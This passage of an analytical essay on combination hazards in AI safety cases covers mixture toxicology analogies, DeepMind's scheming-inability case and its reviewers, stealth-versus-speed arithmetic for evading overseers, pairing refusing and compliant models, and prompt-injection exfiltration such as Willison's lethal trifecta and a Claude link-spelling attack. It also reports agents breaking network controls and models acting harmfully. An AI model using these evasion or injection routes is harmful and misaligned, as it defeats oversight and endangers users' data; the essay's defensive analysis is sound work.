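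The right size for the factor is hard to determine because real mixtures vary. Collaborative for Health and Environment's *Webinar Highlights Addressing Chemical Mixtures Opportunities for the REACH revision* reports that case studies suggest values from 4 to 500. The proposal's supporters suggest starting with a modest factor and revising it as data accumulate. Even a well-chosen factor mainly allows for chemicals' effects adding up. If five chemicals each take up exactly a fifth of the safe total, they leave no margin for synergy.

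Rudén's *European Researchers Urge Introduction of the Mixture Assessment Factor (MAF) in REACH* (2025), written by a toxicologist on behalf of 250 scientists, asks the European Commission to add the factor to REACH, the EU's main law on industrial chemicals. Cefic, the chemical industry's European trade association, opposes this. Its *Action 6 Avoid integrating MAF in REACH* (2025) argues that a blanket factor would force makers of paints, fertilisers and adhesives to reformulate products and carry out more safety assessments.

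On 27 April 2026, Environment Commissioner Jessika Roswall announced that the Commission would not propose a full revision of REACH. An internal review board had rejected a first version in September 2025, according to National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). The Commission can still amend the law's technical annexes. In August, the European Commission's *Researchers call for greater consideration of chemical mixtures* (2026) publicised the *Science* proposal and left open the possibility of future amendments. But as of 1 September 2026, EU law did not require the factor, according to National Law Review's *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?*

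### What carries over to AI

Cedergreen, Martin and Kortenkamp wrote about chemicals, so any lesson for AI is an argument by analogy. Independent action is the easiest part to transfer because it is a general rule about separate chances of harm. The earlier calculation about 1,000 agents, each with a small chance of escaping, used the same formula.

Concentration addition is harder to apply to AI capabilities because they have no common dose scale. A toxicologist can say that two very different chemicals are each present at 0.2 of their EC50, since both produce the same effect at some concentration. Nobody can express situational awareness and long-horizon planning as fractions of the amount that would cause a given harm, and if the harm requires both, no such amount exists for either one alone.

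Both rules fail when none of the capabilities causes the harm alone. Each capability then contributes zero toxic units, however strong it is, and independent action also gives it a zero, so the predicted danger of the combination is zero. The closest case in toxicology is potentiation, which Martin and colleagues had to leave out of their recalculation. Their finding that most mixtures are close to additive is therefore little reassurance about combination hazards.

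It would still be useful to state a default prediction before testing the whole, as toxicologists do. For a task that needs several skills, a simple default is to multiply the success rates for each skill. Multiplying Irregular's three single-skill scores gives 33% for GPT-5.3-Codex, 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 52% for GPT-6 Astra. The models actually scored 0%, 27% and 59% on Irregular's multi-stage scenarios. The prediction was far too high for GPT-5.3-Codex and slightly too low for GPT-6 Astra.

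This comparison is crude, because the single-skill scores come from different challenges and the skills may not be independent. But stating a default rule at least makes its errors visible. Someone who had used GPT-5.3-Codex to correct the rule would have concluded that the rule exaggerates the danger, and would have been wrong about GPT-6 Astra.

Developers could also add a margin, such as treating a model as dangerous when its estimated success rate reaches half the level that would worry them, but the size of the margin is hard to choose. Toxicologists can defend a factor of two or ten because they have compared predictions with results for hundreds of mixtures. To build a similar record for AI, developers would need many tests of both the separate capabilities and the whole task, on the same models and under the same conditions. Until they have one, any margin they choose is mostly a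 judgement about how cautious to be.

Even a good record might not stay valid for long. An azole fungicide blocks the same enzymes this year as last year, so old experiments are still informative about new mixtures. A developer can retrain a model or give it new tools within weeks, and either change could affect how its capabilities work together. Kortenkamp advised repeating the experiments when moving from yeast to animals, and AI developers may have to repeat theirs for each major model.

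The azoles are dangerous in mixtures because they disable a defence that normally limits the damage from other poisons. Situational awareness could weaken oversight in a similar way. Capabilities that weaken safeguards, such as hiding activity or recognising tests, may therefore deserve developers' attention first, even when they do no harm alone.

AI systems also differ from chemicals in that they may choose how to combine their skills and tools. A capable system pursuing a goal could try different combinations until it found one that worked. The antifouling chemicals give some idea of how much selection can matter. Their rate of synergy was high, reaching 20 out of 33 mixtures with three or four ingredients, and Cedergreen thinks this is probably because manufacturers choose ingredients that strengthen one another.

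The rarity of synergy is much less reassuring when an AI system is searching for synergistic combinations to get past its safeguards, because it might need only one. If pairs of AI capabilities were synergistic only as often as Cedergreen's pesticide mixtures, twenty capabilities would still include about 13 synergistic pairs out of 190.

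## Whether a missing capability can be replaced

An AI system that lacks a capability may get around the gap, which is the main objection to arguing that a system is safe because it lacks one capability. In a similar way, a man who reads almost no Italian can still find out what is in an Italian letter by phoning the sender, working out most of it from his excellent Spanish, or asking a neighbour to translate.

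Overlooking a single route to the harm can make the limit much too low. In the earlier example, the harm required capabilities A and B, which the system had with probabilities 0.9 and 0.05, so the limit was 0.05. Suppose a third capability, C, can replace B, and the system has C with probability 0.30. The probability that it has B or C could then be as high as 0.35, which becomes the new limit.

The system lacks A with probability 0.1 and lacks C with probability 0.7, so it has both with probability at least 0.2. The true probability is therefore at least four times the original limit. Better tests of B wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the extra danger comes from C.

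### Routes that leave out stealth

Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro relied on the claim that severe harm requires both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes routes that don't require both. For example, a model with good situational awareness but little stealth might persuade employees to relax their oversight, or act openly if the people around it approved. In one of DeepMind's tests, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection. Persuading a company to drop its safeguards would be much harder, but the result suggests persuasion could sometimes replace stealth.

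The reviewers also describe three scenarios in which an employee's mistake lets a model cause severe harm. They list the capabilities that each one requires:

| Scenario | Capabilities the model needs |
|---|---|
| A researcher gives a model too much access in a test environment | Cybersecurity skill and long-horizon planning |
| An engineer lets a coding assistant change important systems without proper review | Writing and modifying code |
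| A security engineer rushes through a fix from a tool that looks for vulnerabilities | Cybersecurity skill, and writing and modifying code |

Stealth and situational awareness would help in these scenarios, but the reviewers consider neither necessary. No other capability appears in all three rows, so a developer couldn't rule out all three by showing that a model lacks one capability. The reviewers based the scenarios on analysis, not experiments, and call them moderately plausible if a company has no additional safeguards.

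### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

The reviewers also give two real examples of severe damage without stealth. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers put the losses at $2 billion or more in the UK alone, although £2.3 billion is the upper estimate in the news report they cite. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

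In both cases, the faulty software reached live systems through a trusted channel and ordinary checks failed to stop it, without staff needing to hide anything. CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

Both events were accidents, whereas DeepMind was mainly concerned with a model that deliberately causes harm and hides what it is doing. Accidents are still fair counterexamples to DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, since CrowdStrike's employees did so by mistake.

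Such accidents are weaker evidence about what deliberate harm requires. A company may release thousands of updates before one causes a disaster, and nobody has to plan it. A saboteur has to work out which change would do the damage, get it approved and avoid suspicion in the meantime, which takes knowledge of the system and probably some stealth. But the stealth has to last only until the change takes effect, and the damage can follow quickly, as when Knight lost its money in less than an hour. A harmful change that looks like an honest mistake may therefore require much less than top human-level stealth.

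The reviewers briefly mention a third case, in which the French bank Société Générale announced in 2008 that a trader had hidden unauthorised trades and cost it about €4.9 billion. This is a better counter-example, because the trader was trying to avoid detection and the loss was well above $1 billion. DeepMind could reply that he was unusually good at avoiding the bank's checks, which he knew from an earlier job there.

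### When one strength offsets another weakness

A compensating capability makes up for weakness in another. According to the reviewers, DeepMind acknowledged that a model might need less stealth if it acted faster than people could, had more opportunities to cause harm than a human employee, or wrote code that people couldn't understand. The stealth needed to cause harm would then depend on the model's other abilities, so no single pass mark for stealth would be right for every model.

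Speed is the easiest of these to calculate. Suppose a harmful operation takes T hours, and overseers have a chance h of noticing it in each hour. The chance that the operation finishes unnoticed is (1 − h)ᵀ. A stealthier model has a lower h, and a faster one has a lower T. The table shows how stealthy a model must be to have an even chance of finishing unnoticed:

| Hours the operation takes | Highest hourly chance of detection |
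|---|---|
| 100 | 0.7% |
| 20 | 3.4% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 1 | 50% |

On a graph of stealth against speed, these points form a downward curve, because a faster model needs less stealth. A fixed stealth threshold would be a horizontal line. If testers set it at a 0.7% hourly chance of detection, they would treat a model with a 10% hourly chance as safe, even though that model would have a 59% chance of finishing a five-hour operation unnoticed.

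One capability may also compensate for another only up to a point. A very fast model can't copy a file it has no way to reach. If the curve levels off at some minimum amount of stealth, a model below that minimum can't make up the difference with speed. An inability argument could then use that minimum as its threshold, but the testers would have to show that it exists.

### Access in place of awareness

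The environment may also supply what a model lacks. Barrett and colleagues argue that a model may not need situational awareness if its developers have given it a privileged account, overly broad tools or the relevant information. Scaffolding could provide some stealth by linking steps that each look harmless into a harmful sequence. A test of the model alone would miss both kinds of help.

A misconfigured environment can make a capability unnecessary, as several security incidents in 2026 show. Raftari (2026) compares them in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents had to break through network controls to reach the internet. In a separate set of incidents, Anthropic's models could reach real organisations' systems without that skill because a misconfigured test environment had already given them live internet access.

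Low situational awareness may even have contributed to the harm in Anthropic's incidents. Raftari describes one model that mistook real systems for part of the exercise, and another that stopped once it recognised that its target was real. For accidents like these, a low awareness score could be a reason to worry. But better awareness might not have been enough to prevent the harm, because Anthropic also found that its models were willing to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow goal.

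Copies of the same model can also combine their access. Barrett and colleagues warn that many copies, each with limited permissions, could together come close to controlling a whole network. The copies would need a way to communicate, such as the message board that OpenAI's agents used.

### Two models that seem safe alone

Different models can make up for each other's weaknesses too. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) paired capable models that usually refuse harmful requests with models that usually comply but often lack the skill. In one experiment, the pairs attempted 300 tasks to write programs with deliberate security flaws. The researchers also tested each model alone, in one go and in stages, to check whether any improvement came from combining the models.

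Claude 3 Opus, the most capable model in the experiment, never succeeded alone. The table gives each weaker model's better result alone and its result with Claude 3 Opus:

| Weaker model | Alone | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 50% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 31% |

Llama 2 70B gives the clearest evidence of a combination hazard, because it and the model it was paired with almost always failed alone but often succeeded together. Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B already succeeded alone about a quarter of the time, so it is hard to call them safe. Llama 2 13B gained very little, perhaps because it was too weak to use the help.

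The pairs combined Claude 3 Opus, which had the skill for the harmful task but refused to help with it, with weaker models that were willing to help. Claude 3 Opus never had to produce anything harmful itself, so testing whether it refuses harmful requests would not have revealed the danger.

The exact rates are less certain than the overall pattern because Jones and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge the results, and an AI model had written the tasks. But the improvement also appeared in other experiments. On 130 tasks that involved writing hacking scripts, Mixtral 8x7B succeeded 11% of the time alone and 22% with Claude 3 Opus.

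*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) later found a similar effect with newer models, using 50 multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology. When asked directly, GPT-5 gave the correct answer only 1.3% of the time, mainly because it refused. Two methods of combining it with a weaker model raised this to 45% and 51%. If each question had four options, guessing would score about 25%, so the combinations beat guessing by about 20 to 26 percentage points.

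Combining models made much less difference when the capable model rarely refused. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 78% when asked directly and 81% to 82% in combination. Fifty questions are too few for precise estimates, and GPT-5 is no longer one of the most capable models. Results for later models could be higher or lower, depending on their safeguards.

A developer can't prevent such combinations by controlling only its own model. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that in late 2025, open-source models accounted for about a third of usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many AI models. Someone who wants to pair a commercial model with a less restricted one therefore has many to choose from.

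### Whether catastrophe needs all three of Carlsmith's properties

A person can also supply what a model lacks. Carlsmith's account of catastrophe requires a system with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Some critics argue that advanced capability is enough, because people can do the planning and understand the wider situation. The people behind Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, chose the target and planned the attack themselves. The critics worry that a government or small group could use a far more capable system to seize power before AI systems can plan strategically for themselves.

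One answer is that the person and the machine together still have all three properties. Carlsmith was also writing about AI systems that seek power against people's wishes, so a catastrophe that a person directs doesn't refute his argument. If a test shows that a model can't plan strategically, the model is less likely to seize power by itself, but a person could still use it to do so.

A person can direct only so many AI systems at once, and their instructions leave evidence that others may discover. An independent AI system might not have these limits. Whether a person can replace a system's missing ability to make strategic decisions therefore depends largely on how often the operation requires one. A person could easily make one decision a week, but couldn't keep up with one every few seconds.

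### Listing the routes

Developers who use inability arguments can search for substitute routes to harm before relying on a missing capability to limit risk. Barrett and colleagues first described the deployed system as 11 components, including the model, its memory and tools, and the people who supervise it. They then looked for ways the system could cause severe harm, and for ways an earlier model might weaken safeguards in ways a later model could exploit. For each route, they considered which capabilities were necessary and which were only helpful.

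Computers can do part of this work. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proposes writing rules for what capabilities make possible together. For the stolen files, one rule would be that access to the server and the ability to persuade an employee together make theft possible. A program starts with a list of the system's capabilities, adds everything the rules allow, and repeats this until nothing new appears. If theft is on the final list, the system has a route to it.

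Such combinations are common even in harmless work. In a sample of 900 recorded multi-tool tasks, Spera found that about 43% included a step with more than one prerequisite. Spera also proves that two agents can be safe separately but unsafe together. The proof is simple and needs only one harm that requires a capability from each agent. He has a commercial interest in the approach, since a provisional patent covers his methods.

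Checking one system in this way is fairly quick, but listing every minimal sufficient set can be impractical. If a harm has 20 steps and there are two ways to do each one, there are more than a million minimal sufficient sets. More generally, Franco and Gershenson (2026) show in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that no algorithm can always predict whether an agent will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. If the agent has limited memory and running time, the check is possible in principle but may take far too long. Despite these results, testers can still check a particular, simple system.

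A larger problem is that the program can't use a rule nobody has written. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes its risk categories as "not exhaustive or mutually exclusive". Testers could roughly estimate how many routes they have missed by asking two teams to list routes separately. Suppose one team finds 12 routes, the other finds 10, and 8 appear on both lists. Together they have found 14, and a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations gives a total of 12 × 10 / 8, or 15. The real number is probably higher, because both teams are likely to find the obvious routes and miss the obscure ones.

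Listing routes therefore works best for a system with a small, fixed set of tools and users. For a general-purpose model, testers should at least raise the bound to allow for routes they haven't found.

### Bounding a step that every route shares

A developer doesn't need a complete list of the routes to a harm if it can find a step that every route requires. Suppose a thief must enter one particular room to steal a company's files, and the chance of an intruder getting in is 0.02. The chance of theft is then at most 0.02, however many ways there are to pick the lock or deceive the guard.

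The shared step may be an affordance rather than a capability. The reviewers' three scenarios require different skills, but in each one an employee gives the model too much access or checks its work too little. In the CrowdStrike and Knight Capital cases, faulty software reached live systems through a trusted route. Limiting how far a change can spread before someone checks it would reduce the danger from both accidents and sabotage.

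This makes the argument partly a control argument, because it depends on the restriction holding. It works well if people control the step and the model can't bypass it, but badly if the model can get the access itself, as OpenAI's agents did when they reached the internet.

### Limiting the claim to one deployment

A developer can also make a narrower claim. DeepMind's headline claim was that its model could not cause severe harm even if misaligned, but its argument covered only covert harm within the company. Barrett and colleagues recommended stating that limit. They also suggested making the claim conditional on particular oversight measures, so that the safety case wouldn't apply where those measures were missing.

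A restricted deployment can make an inability argument much easier to defend. An internal coding assistant with no internet access, fixed permissions and a small group of known users has far fewer possible substitutes for a missing capability than a public chatbot. The argument holds only under those conditions, so the developer would have to review it before adding a tool.

The approach is much less useful for a model that anyone can download. Users can run it with whatever tools, instructions and other models they like, so the developer can't limit the claim to a single deployment. When people use a model through the developer's own service, the developer can restrict some tools but usually can't see what else they are using.

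### Setting thresholds jointly

When one capability can compensate for another, a developer can set a limit on the combination. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends evaluating how capabilities and models interact, and leaving a margin of safety. For misuse, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes basing thresholds on expected harm, which developers would estimate by modelling specific scenarios and the conditions of a model's release.

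In the example of speed and stealth, a developer could require that a harmful operation have no more than a 5% chance of finishing unnoticed. Suppose an operation takes a model 100 hours and overseers have a 5% chance of noticing it each hour. The operation then has about a 0.6% chance of finishing unnoticed, so the model meets the requirement. If a later version takes only 20 hours and is no stealthier, the chance rises to about 36%. The later version fails the requirement, even though a limit on stealth alone would not have detected any change.

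Joint thresholds work only if the developer knows roughly how the capabilities trade off. The formula here assumes that overseers are equally alert every hour, which is unlikely in a real company. A developer that doesn't know the tradeoff could set the stealth limit for the fastest model it expects to build. If that model needed only an hour, the limit in the table would be a 50% hourly chance of detection. This would be safer than a limit based on a slow model, but the developer would treat some harmless models as dangerous.

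## Whether the tested combination is the one later used

If a harm requires three capabilities or affordances and an AI system has two of them when it is tested, someone may add the third later without realising that it completes the set. A flat can become dangerous in the same way. A building inspector correctly approves it in summer, but the tenant later seals the draughty windows and then brings in a gas heater, so the flat can now fill with carbon monoxide.

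### What can change after the test

At least five kinds of change can supply a missing part. The times in the table are rough.

| Change | What it can supply | Who controls it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Planning steps, recovery from errors, repeated attempts | Whoever builds the application | Hours to weeks |
| Tools and permissions | Access to data, networks or equipment | The user, or the company deploying the agent | Minutes |
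| Persistent memory | Information carried from one session to another | The application's builder, and often the user | Grows with use |
| More computing time per answer | Longer reasoning, more attempts | Whoever pays, within the service's limits | At once |
| Fine-tuning | Skill in a narrow field, or willingness to help with harm | The developer, or anyone who has the model's weights | Days to weeks |

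Scaffolding can take over work that a model does badly. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, studied a task in which an agent downloads trade records from an unreliable service, removes duplicates and submits a clean set. The standard scaffold did all of this, so the seven models in one comparison submitted identical records. The researchers then left these steps to the models and checked the results against the correct records. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.974 out of 1, while Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 7B scored zero. To make up for the weakest models, the scaffold's writer had to know every step in advance, which is much harder for an attack on an unfamiliar network.

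Tools and permissions can change fastest. A model that writes convincing fraudulent emails can't send one until someone connects it to an email account, which takes a few minutes. The person who connects it may never have seen the test results.

With persistent memory, the conditions for a harm no longer have to be present at the same time. An agent might read a malicious instruction on a web page on Monday, save it in its notes, and act on it on Thursday, when it has access to the payroll. A test that starts with an empty memory would miss this.

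More computing time lets a model reason for longer or make more attempts. Extra attempts help only if someone can recognise a success. It is easy to check whether a stolen password works, but harder to check whether a new chemical process does.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further, usually on a small set of examples. It can add a skill, and it can weaken the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and change the model without the developer's permission. A developer that keeps the weights private can control who fine-tunes the model.

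### How large the gains can be

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to measure such improvements on one scale. Their measure, the compute-equivalent gain, is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to raise a model's score by the same amount. A gain of 5 means that the improvement raises the score on that test as much as training with five times the compute would.

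| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Computing cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a calculator, a search engine and other simple tools | More than 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Using a web browser | More than 13 on answering questions | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Picking the best of 100 solutions | More than 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |
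| An agent scaffold with planning and memory | More than 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times higher |

Most of the improvements studied had gains above 5, and the extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The model in the first row had 6.7 billion parameters, but with its tools it did better on those tests than GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Davidson and colleagues took these figures from other researchers' experiments and didn't have high confidence in any single one. Researchers may also choose tests on which their own methods do well. No one can safely multiply the gains, either. Two improvements with gains of 5 and 20 would have a combined gain of 100 if the gains multiplied, but Davidson and colleagues suspected diminishing returns and had too little data to check.

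The measure fails when an improvement supplies something that no amount of training could. A model without a network connection can't send a file however long its developer trains it, so the measure can't assign a meaningful value to the gain from connecting it. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this problem for agents that run code or browse the web. The problem is serious for combination hazards, because the missing part is often an affordance. They also mention researchers who had connected a model to robotic equipment for synthesising chemicals, an addition that could matter a great deal even if the measure didn't capture it.

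The 2023 figures are now mainly of historical interest. Developers train tool use and step-by-step reasoning into their models, so tests of current models already include some of these gains. More recent studies measure the effect of scaffolding in other units. On τ-bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that switching between four scaffolds changed the same model's score by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1, and also changed the ranking of the models.

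In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) ran one six-step software task under seven scaffolds. A small model finished the task under all seven, but its cost was 139 times higher under the most expensive scaffold than under the cheapest. The study did not test anything dangerous, but a tester with a fixed budget could see a model fail under one scaffold when it would have succeeded under another.

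### Safety scores in four configurations

Scaffolding can also change how safely a model appears to behave. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) asked six models the same questions directly and through three scaffolds, and analysed 60,112 answers. The four benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and whether a model refuses the right requests.

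| Configuration | How it works | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The model answers the question in one go | 75.9% |
| ReAct | The model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools | 75.1% |
| Multi-agent | A second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first may revise it once | 75.0% |
| Map-reduce | The model splits the question into parts, answers them separately and combines the results | 68.6% |

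These averages are only a rough summary, because "safe" means something different on each benchmark. They also obscure large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 percentage points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, but the average change across models was only 0.4 points.

Much of the overall drop under map-reduce may come from the format of the benchmarks. Three of the four used multiple-choice questions, and when a model split a question into parts, it usually left out the answer options. Gringras put the options back for 200 questions and retested five models. This recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four of them, but none for Llama 4.

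The study provides little evidence about dangerous capabilities, because Gringras did not test any. He left out cyberattacks, weapons and deception because testing them could reveal new methods of attack. The scaffolds also gave the models very few tools. ReAct had a calculator, a scratchpad and a way to search the question's text, but no internet access. The small average change under ReAct is therefore no reason to expect that a scaffold with real hacking tools would make little difference to an attack.

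The results are more informative about safeguards that depend on a model's behaviour. Llama 4 refused 94.4% of unsafe requests in direct use, but 83.2% under map-reduce. Gringras concludes that developers need to test safety in each configuration. He notes that the leading developers already use scaffolds when they test for dangerous capabilities, but not when they run the ordinary safety benchmarks they publish with their models.

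### The lethal trifecta

Sometimes the parts of a combination hazard are all permissions. The software developer Simon Willison described the best-known case. In Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), the danger arises when an agent has three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, such as web pages or emails from strangers
- a way to communicate with the outside world

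The combination is dangerous because language models can't reliably distinguish their user's instructions from instructions in the text they read. Exploiting this weakness is called prompt injection. For example, an attacker could email someone whose AI assistant manages their inbox, and tell the assistant to forward any password-reset messages and delete the originals. If the assistant obeys, the attacker can take over the victim's accounts. This can happen even if the assistant has no hacking skill or harmful goals.

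With any two of the permissions, the theft fails:

| Permissions | Why the theft fails |
|---|---|
| Private data and untrusted content | A hidden instruction may make the agent look up secrets, but the agent can't send them out |
| Private data and outside communication | The agent could send secrets out, but the attacker has no way to tell it to |
| Untrusted content and outside communication | The attacker may control the agent, but it has no secrets to send |

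If a model obeys hidden instructions, the three permissions are therefore together enough for this kind of theft, and all three are needed. Removing any one of them stops the attack, whereas a filter for malicious instructions only makes it less likely to work. Willison is deeply suspicious of filters that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because 95% is a very poor result in security. An attacker who makes 20 independent attempts against such a filter has about a 64% chance of getting at least one through.

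Users often assemble the combination themselves. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets people mix tools from different suppliers. A supplier can make its own tool safe but can't control what users connect it to. Some tools contain the whole combination on their own. One for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, could read public comments from strangers, open private code and publish changes.

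Outside communication is usually the easiest permission to remove, but an agent may have many ways to send data. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a collection of his notes up to August 2026, includes several attacks that got around restrictions on outside communication. In one, Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact only approved sites, but these included Anthropic's own service, so an attacker could have the agent upload files to the attacker's Anthropic account.

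Another attack used Claude's memories of earlier conversations as the private data. Claude's web tool blocked addresses that the model had made up, which should have prevented Claude from putting secrets into a web address. But the tool could follow links on pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and got Claude to spell out the user's name by following them. He also obtained the user's home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

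### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta turned the same idea into a design rule in October 2025. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session: the ability to process untrustworthy inputs, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the ability to change things or communicate externally (as reproduced in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two*, 2025). An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions, according to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*.

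The rule was popular with people who prefer fixed limits to filters. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a security blog post, welcomed Meta's admission that prompt injection is an unsolved weakness in all language models. But the rule has several problems.

Meta's diagram labelled every combination of two properties "Safe", which is too strong. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's, because it covers changing things as well as sending data. A limit of two properties therefore allows an agent that reads strangers' web pages and can place orders or delete files. Such an agent could do real damage if it followed an attacker's instructions, even with no private data to steal.

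Many useful agents also need all three. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) opens with an imaginary assistant, Email-Bot, that reads messages from various senders, searches the user's inbox and sends replies. The security company Evoke Security (2025) uses Email-Bot to argue that the rule's logic is faulty, and points out that Meta warns against treating the rule as sufficient.

For an agent like Email-Bot, the rule depends on supervision, and people may be poor supervisors. In an Anthropic study, 1,053 paid testers approved or refused a coding agent's actions. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic says its auto mode, which checks actions automatically, would have blocked 89% of these commands. Willison finds it plausible that constant requests for approval wear people down, but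 notes that auto mode would still have let 11% through.

Anthropic also paid an outside company to try prompt injection against auto mode. None of its 720 attempts succeeded, but they covered only 72 scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 4% on the success rate in similar scenarios. A real attacker could also look for a scenario unlike any of those tested. Willison gives the example of a harmless-looking software package with instructions for the agent to run a second, malicious package as part of a routine test. He wants more independent confirmation before he accepts that Anthropic has solved the problem.

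Memory can undermine the rule too, because the rule applies to one session at a time. In a session with no private data, an agent could read a malicious page and save its instructions to memory. In a later session, the agent could have access to private data and be able to communicate externally, but read no new untrusted content. Both sessions seem to follow the rule, but together they complete the trifecta. Anyone applying the rule should therefore treat memories from untrusted sources as untrusted content.

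Guidance still favours limits that don't rely on the model's judgement. OpenAI tells companies that their controls on an agent's permissions must work even when the agent is mistaken or misaligned. In June 2026 it began offering ordinary ChatGPT users Lockdown Mode, which restricts the network requests that could carry data to an attacker. Hidden instructions can still reach the model and could make its answers wrong. The mode also makes ChatGPT less useful, so OpenAI recommends it mainly for people at higher risk.

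### Preparing for later changes

Developers can allow for some later improvements by testing a model with the strongest scaffolding available. For a monotone harm, that test also covers weaker configurations. Davidson and colleagues recommend such testing but treat the result as a lower bound, since someone may soon invent a better scaffold. Testers also need to check which tools an agent actually used. Alier Forment and colleagues found that agents in their software task frequently ignored the tools they were supposed to use, so the researchers sometimes tested a different combination from the one they had set up.

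A margin can cover improvements that nobody has invented yet. Suppose a harm becomes possible at the ability level a model reaches with 100 units of training compute, and later improvements could bring a compute-equivalent gain of 20. Safeguards should then start at the level a model reaches with 5 units. Developers can also set a low pass mark, which makes some allowance for users who try repeatedly. Davidson and colleagues cite a 2023 Anthropic policy that counted a dangerous task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time.

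Margins are much less useful for permissions, because an agent either has a permission or it doesn't. An agent with two parts of the lethal trifecta could score zero on every test of data theft, and the score wouldn't show that connecting the third part would make the agent vulnerable.

For permissions, it makes more sense for the developer to decide in advance which changes require a new test. These might include adding outside communication or persistent memory, greatly increasing the computing time per answer, or fine-tuning in a dangerous field. Testing every configuration would be impractical, but if the developer knows the smallest combinations that are enough to create a danger, it can re-test only when a change would complete one. It could also give test results an expiry date to catch changes that nobody reported. DeepMind similarly expected its conclusion about Gemini 2.5 Pro to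 hold for four months.

Re-testing works only if the developer learns about a change and can delay it until the test is finished. If a customer can add a tool in five minutes and the test takes three weeks, the customer could use the untested combination for those three weeks. Developers that run models on their own servers can watch for risky changes and block them, which Davidson and colleagues say could reduce the need for a margin.

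Restricting permissions is the most reliable of these measures when the harm depends on tools or access that people control. Nobody has to predict how capable the model will become, unless it becomes able to get the tools or access itself. The main drawbacks are that the model becomes less useful and that people have to find every route around the restrictions, as the attacks on Claude's approved sites and links showed.

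### Models that anyone can download

Most of these measures weaken or fail once a developer publishes a model's weights, because the developer can no longer see who is changing the model, set permissions or withdraw it. The developer can still re-test the model when a better scaffold appears, and the result might help defenders or inform the next release.

Testing before release therefore has to cover much more, including fine-tuning by people who want to remove the safeguards. Davidson and colleagues put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at around $50 million. Fine-tuning at 0.1% of that cost would take $50,000, and at 0.01% it would take $5,000. GPT-4's weights were never public, but at the same percentages a small company or a criminal group could afford to fine-tune a comparable open model.

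A margin can still work for an open model if the developer applies it before release, but it has to allow for better scaffolding and cheaper computing over all the years people use the model. If the margin turned out to be too small, the developer couldn't add safeguards later.

Permissions still protect people who run an open model for themselves. A company can keep a downloaded model away from private data or the internet, which protects the company from the lethal trifecta as well as it would with a commercial model. A criminal running the same model would give it every permission it needed.

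## Whether non-additive effects can be predicted

Whether a joint effect is additive and whether anyone can predict it are separate questions, though people who write about AI often treat them as one. Mixing bleach and ammonia does far more harm than the sum of what each does alone, but any chemist can predict this. An additive effect can also be unpredictable, as with the total of two dice. If the effects of combining AI capabilities are non-additive but predictable, developers can estimate the danger by finding the right rule. If nobody can predict them, developers need a wide safety margin or a test of the whole task.

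### A ten-step task

Suppose a task has ten independent steps and a model has to get all of them right. If the model succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it completes the whole task 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task about 90% of the time. This might look like a sudden jump to someone who saw only the final result, but anyone who knew the success rate per step could have calculated it in advance.

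The change is also non-additive. Say that the first five steps depend on skill A and the last five on skill B:

| Success per step, skill A | Success per step, skill B | Whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 35% |
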